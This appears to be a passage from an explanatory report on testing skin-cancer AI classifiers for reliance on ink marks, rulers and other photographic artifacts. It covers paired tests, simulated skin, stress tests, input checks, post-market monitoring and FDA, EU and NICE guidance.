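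Testing with real ink on skin is more realistic than editing images digitally, but it cannot easily establish a bound of 1%. Zimmermann and colleagues measured a 7.5% rate of change between ordinary photographs, and at that rate 300 melanomas would produce about 22 changes even without ink. Digital editing avoids this problem, so a practical compromise is to add the artifact digitally to about 300 melanomas, then mark a smaller number of real lesions to check that real ink affects the scores similarly.

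Testers can use the same 300 melanomas to test for the effect of every artifact. But each scale bar design needs its own test, because only four of the six in the Heidelberg experiment substantially worsened classification.

### Could simulated skin make this cheaper?

A developer can reasonably object to the number of biopsies required. At the rate in the study by Miller and colleagues, collecting 300 melanomas would take about 980 biopsies. Public archives contain many more melanomas, but these may already be in a classifier's training data.

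OASIS, a simulator by Sizikova and colleagues at the FDA, is one possible answer. It builds a 20 mm square block of skin containing a lesion, with 27 adjustable settings for the skin, and calculates how the skin would look to a camera. Rulers, colour charts and dark frames are objects in the simulated scene, while hair and visible blood vessels are part of the skin model. Rendering the scene with and without one of these gives a matched pair of images and an exact outline of the artifact.

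The team produced 48,642 images in this way. Each took about two minutes, so the full set would take 68 days on a single graphics processor, although many images can be generated in parallel. That is much cheaper than collecting biopsies. But the five artifacts do not include ink, for which the evidence from a marketed device is strongest.

So far, the researchers have tested the simulated images only on segmentation. Adding them to a small set of real training images improved the lesion outlines on darker skin but made no significant difference on lighter skin. The researchers did not test diagnosis, because diagnosing skin cancer normally requires a biopsy, which is impossible for a simulated lesion. The simulated lesions also do not represent any particular disease.

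Simulated lesions include no melanomas, so they cannot be used to measure how many melanomas a classifier would miss. They can still be used in a paired test, which compares a classifier's scores for the same lesion with and without a ruler and needs no diagnosis. If adding a ruler raised the scores of a thousand simulated lesions, the developer would have reason to test rulers on real ones.

The other objection is that the simulation isn't fully realistic. Its light is simpler than a real dermatoscope's, and a company could blame a bad result on the simulation. Sizikova and colleagues trained an image editor on the simulated pairs. It removed hair and dark frames from real photographs well but struggled with rulers and colour charts, presumably because the real ones look different from the simulated ones.

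The editor can also add artifacts to real ISIC photographs. These edited photographs may be more useful for testing classifiers because the lesions have a known diagnosis. The researchers judged the edits only by eye, so a developer would first have to check that the editor had not also altered the lesion, a side effect Rahman and colleagues found in another diffusion model. For ink, Sizikova and colleagues cite an existing tool that adds ink markings, rulers and bubbles cut from real dermoscopic images.

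OASIS is a research tool, not an official requirement, and its developers say that their article does not represent FDA policy. Under the FDA's draft, a company may include synthetic data in an application but should explain how it made the data and why they suit the purpose.

### Small changes that should not matter

A stress test changes a photograph in ways that do not affect the correct diagnosis. In *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness of image-based diagnostic artificial intelligence*, Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021) tested networks that matched dermatologists on the usual measures. They rotated and flipped the images and varied the brightness and contrast. (This is not the Young team that compared saliency maps.)

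These changes led to wrong classifications for between 6.5% and 22% of lesions, depending on the dataset. In one set of 101 lesions from a veterans' hospital, 16 received inconsistent classifications. The median change in the melanoma score across three datasets was only 0.014, but some lesions had scores close enough to the threshold, or sensitive enough to the change, to cross it.

Developers usually add rotated and recoloured copies of images to the training set to prevent this, but the networks were still unstable. Averaging the scores of several altered copies of each test image did not improve the AUC.

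The researchers also compared ordinary photographs of the same lesion from the same visit. The network gave conflicting results for 24 of 79 lesions (30%). This figure is not directly comparable with the 7.5% that Zimmermann and colleagues measured for the marketed product, because a lesion counted as inconsistent if the results for any of its photographs differed, and clinics often take such photographs from different angles and at different magnifications.

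Developers can also use a public benchmark that Maron, Schlager and colleagues released in 2021 with *A benchmark for neural network robustness in skin cancer classification*. It contains 319 biopsy-verified dermoscopic images (194 melanomas and 125 nevi) and two sets of altered versions. One set imitates poor image quality, and the other tests how stable a classifier is under small changes. All four networks that the researchers tested were susceptible to both. The researchers keep the diagnoses secret and score the results that developers send in, which makes it harder to tune a classifier to the test.

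A classifier can pass a stress test of this kind and still rely on a shortcut. Rotating a photograph doesn't add ink, so the test doesn't show how the classifier responds to ink. The score can also stay steady because the classifier relies on a ruler that remains in the picture. Stress tests are more useful for measuring how much a score varies under changes like rotation, so that a developer can tell whether adding ink changes it more.

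### Keeping artifacts out of the photograph

The simplest protection is to photograph the lesion before anyone marks it. If a patient has many moles and the doctor needs ink to show which one to remove, staff can take the close-up first, then mark the mole and take an overview picture for the surgeon.

Scale bars need not reach the classifier either. Software can store the magnification with the image and draw the scale bar on the doctor's screen, while sending the classifier a copy without the bar. Staff can photograph a colour chart separately under the same light. These measures cost little and require no knowledge of how the classifier works, but they work only if busy staff follow them.

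Software can also check each picture and refuse to classify unsuitable ones, but this leaves some lesions without a result. In April, HealthDay (2026) reported on a study of DERM+, a device from Skin Analytics. The researchers had suitable smartphone pictures, taken through a dermoscopic lens, of 1,074 lesions that doctors had selected for biopsy. Only 992 images passed the device's checks, so about one lesion in thirteen received no result.

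The study's accuracy figures cover only the 992 images that passed. The device detected 118 of the 126 melanomas in those images, a sensitivity of 93.7%. If melanoma was equally common among the 82 rejected images, about 10 more patients with melanoma received no AI result. Counting those as not detected would lower the sensitivity to about 87%. These melanomas could still be found if somebody took another picture or a doctor examined the lesion, so a clinic needs to know what happens after a rejection.

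HealthDay does not say what the checks look for. A check for blur or poor lighting would pass a sharp, well-lit photograph of an inked mole. In its draft, the FDA asks companies to describe their input checks, and a hospital could ask for the same description. It could also submit a few dozen pictures with ink, rulers and colour patches and count how many the software rejects.

Rejecting every picture with an artifact would often be impractical. Wegley and colleagues found ink in only 2.5% of the 2019 ISIC images, but rulers in 14% and dark corners in 36%. Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues found hair in nearly half of the images they counted. Dark corners are also more common with melanomas, partly because large lesions are hard to fit in the frame, so rejecting pictures with dark corners would tend to exclude the patients who most need a result.

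An artifact check can itself fail at a new clinic. The ink detector that Bissoto, Valle and Avila trained on ISIC images did much worse on images from the Atlas. A company would have to validate both its artifact check and its classifier on outside images.

The classifier's own confidence is not a good substitute. Young and colleagues gave their network, trained only on melanomas and nevi, pictures of actinic and seborrheic keratoses. It called these melanoma about as confidently as it did real melanomas. On the photographs from the veterans' hospital, its confidence implied an accuracy of 90.7%, but it was right in 77.2% of cases. Sending only low-confidence cases to a doctor would therefore miss many mistakes.

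### Monitoring after release

A classifier that passed every test can start to fail when the clinic changes. A new dermatoscope might add a scale bar, or a new nurse might mark moles before photographing them. The FDA advises manufacturers to watch for shifts in input data and changes in users' behaviour, and notes that people are less likely to spot a decline in performance when the process is highly automated.

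Each month, a clinic could count how many pictures contain ink, rulers or patches, and compare how often the system flags pictures with and without them. A sudden rise in inked pictures would be a warning before anyone knew the diagnoses.

The manufacturer could keep a fixed set of paired images and run it through every new version. This takes almost no effort once the images exist, and any change in the results must come from the software. The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers changes that a manufacturer sets out in advance, and a paired artifact test would fit into such a plan.

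Checking against the true diagnosis is harder. In England, a hospital can pay less for DERM, the Skin Analytics product that assesses urgent referrals, if it shares later biopsy results with the company. NICE's *The technologies* gives the discounted price as £35.90 per referral. The discount encourages hospitals to report outcomes, but biopsy results reveal few of the cancers the software missed.

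The calculation for paired tests also shows how many cleared patients a hospital would have to follow up. If a hospital follows up 300 randomly chosen cleared patients and finds no cancer, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. Among the 2,100 to 2,600 patients whom the software discharged in the two-site study described earlier, a 1% rate would mean 21 to 26 people with missed cancer. To establish the same limit for pictures with ink, the hospital would have to follow up another 300 cleared patients whose pictures contained it.

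### What regulators and guidelines ask for

One example of confounding in the FDA's draft is a dataset in which all the diseased cases were photographed "with a ruler included (e.g., on clinical images of melanoma)". The draft also recommends testing how robust a device is to reasonably foreseeable changes in its input, as appropriate to the risk. A paired test with ink or a ruler would fit that description, but the draft does not specify one.

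The recommendations are not binding, and finalising them would not make them so. The FDA's web page for the document still marks it as a draft and "Not for implementation". Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finalising it is among the agency's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. According to the draft, the FDA generally does not require a monitoring plan for devices that reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to an existing one.

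European law is more general. The Medical Device Regulation requires software to perform reliably and repeatably for its intended use, and requires manufacturers to collect evidence after release. The AI Act, whose rules for high-risk systems have not yet taken effect, also requires manufacturers to examine data for possible biases and make systems robust against errors. A classifier that relies on ink could breach any of these requirements, but neither law mentions ink or rulers, so the manufacturer and the body that assesses the device have to think of checking for them.

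Under CLEAR Derm, a reporting checklist from an ISIC working group, researchers should describe image artifacts. The checklist applies to published studies rather than products, and researchers can describe the artifacts in a dataset without testing whether they change a classifier's score.

In England, NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) supports the use of DERM for urgent referrals. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* describes this as a conditional three-year recommendation, during which further evidence is to be gathered on whether the device is clinically effective and worth its cost. NICE updated its plan for gathering that evidence in March 2026. NICE did not assess Moleanalyzer pro, the device used in the published experiments on ink and scale bars, because it is not intended for triage. Those experiments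 therefore concern a different device from the one NICE recommends.

The three-year period is an opportunity to run such experiments on DERM. In *NICE recommends DERM for early use within the NHS*, the company's chief executive, Daly, says NICE recommends that a dermatologist also review patients with Fitzpatrick skin types V and VI, the two darkest of six. A hospital could apply the same rule to photographs that contain ink, a ruler or a colour patch until the company has shown that these marks or objects do not change the result.
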